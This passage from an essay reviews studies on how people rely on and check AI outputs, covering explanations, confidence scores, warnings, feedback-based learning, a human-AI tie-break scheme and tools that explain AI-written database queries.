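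Rollwagen and colleagues saw another sign that a display can replace checking. In a second task, they tracked the hospital staff's eye movements while the staff considered six AI-suggested changes to a shift plan. When each suggestion came with a reason, staff spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions, and the share they spent on the plan fell from 73% to 65%. They accepted about the same number of suggestions with or without reasons. The reasons might have been good enough to make some checking unnecessary, but the study did not measure whether the accepted changes were right.

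### Whether checking finds the error

One participant in the medical study reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right. A warning can prompt someone to check again without enabling them to recognize what is wrong.

How much a display helps with that depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two tasks in which the AI was right 60% of the time. 100 people looked for the missing panel in a visual pattern, and 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. "Recovery" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

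| Support | Visual puzzles: recovery | Visual puzzles: accuracy | Logic questions: recovery | Logic questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer plus probabilities for each option | 37.5% | 60.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| AI answer plus the model's explanation | 16.2% | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right, and all the forms of AI support improved on that by similar amounts. The difference in recovery between forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, people were clearly most accurate when shown the model's explanation, rather than probabilities, the AI's answer alone (48.5%) or explanations written by experts (55.5%). The model's explanation was the only form of support that made people more accurate than the AI alone.

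A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line but find it harder to compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture. Cohen and colleagues did not test this directly, and the tasks also used different models. Even with the best support, people left more than half of the AI's errors on the logic questions uncorrected.

An explanation can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In a smaller study by the same team, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, with no rise in confidence. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed level.

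People checking factual claims may most want to see the evidence itself. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested the hypothesis that, in AI-supported fact-checking, explanations of the model's uncertainty would help people decide when to agree with it. These explanations helped no more than explanations of the model's verdict. Participants relied heavily on the underlying evidence and found explanations useful mainly as summaries when the explanations matched that evidence.

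### How supporters of these displays respond

Supporters can argue that most of these experiments tested poor signals. The results with perfectly placed hedges support this argument, and so does *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), in which 30 programmers worked with AI-written code. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability gave no benefit over plain code, but programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. The second signal was closer to what they needed to know, which was where to edit the code.

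Better calibration alone would not be enough, however, since a well-calibrated score can still fail to show a reviewer which drafts to open first.

Another proposal is to ask for the person's judgement first, so that the AI's answer doesn't shape it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a language model's advice and then answer again. The researchers added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain passages or left the answer implicit in the advice. These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance even though people had answered first. In some cases people became more confident after relying on the AI wrongly. Since everyone answered first, the study can't show how much that step helped.

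*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and keeps the judgements separate to the end. One person and the AI each answer a question independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has also answered independently breaks the tie. For a question with two possible answers, where each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the chance of a correct result is:

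h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is higher than for a person or the AI alone. The team needs the second person for 38% of questions. But the formula assumes everyone's errors are independent. Asking a second person would not protect Alex if colleagues also took "items" to mean units.

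People might also learn to read a flawed score if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI answers as correct or wrong from the stated confidence alone, and showed them the true result after each judgement. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident.

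Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the person's own estimate, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%. After each result, the formula adjusts b and w according to how far the estimate was from the truth. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

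The conditions for learning were much better than in an office. The scores were so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time, and feedback came immediately. In an office, an analyst may not learn that a chart was wrong for months, if ever. A team could narrow this gap by showing reviewers the results of its random audits, along with the score each draft had received.

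Feedback can also change overall trust without making people more selective. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Lower bids are a sensible response to a less reliable tool, but they don't show that people could tell which diagrams would fail.

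Linking each warning to a specific check is the most promising approach. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Source links worked better because they made checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also worked better, though the evidence on them is limited. Blanchard and colleagues also note that most studies measure whether people accepted an answer and few measure whether they checked it.

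Some of the clearest evidence comes from database queries. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes SQLucid, a tool that explains an AI-written query in ordinary language, highlights how the explanation relates to the query and lets the user edit it directly to correct a wrong step. In a test with 30 people, participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with two earlier tools. The paper also discusses a study in which such tools gave no benefit, partly because the errors were harder and partly because users had little help testing their repairs.

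A system could use a confidence score to decide when to show a check like this. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* describes a system that shows an answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it, and gives the reason in each case. For Alex, a useful reason would be "This adds up units. Did you want the number of different products?", with a link to the two returned orders. A reviewer could answer that question in seconds without knowing what a score of 0.8 means.
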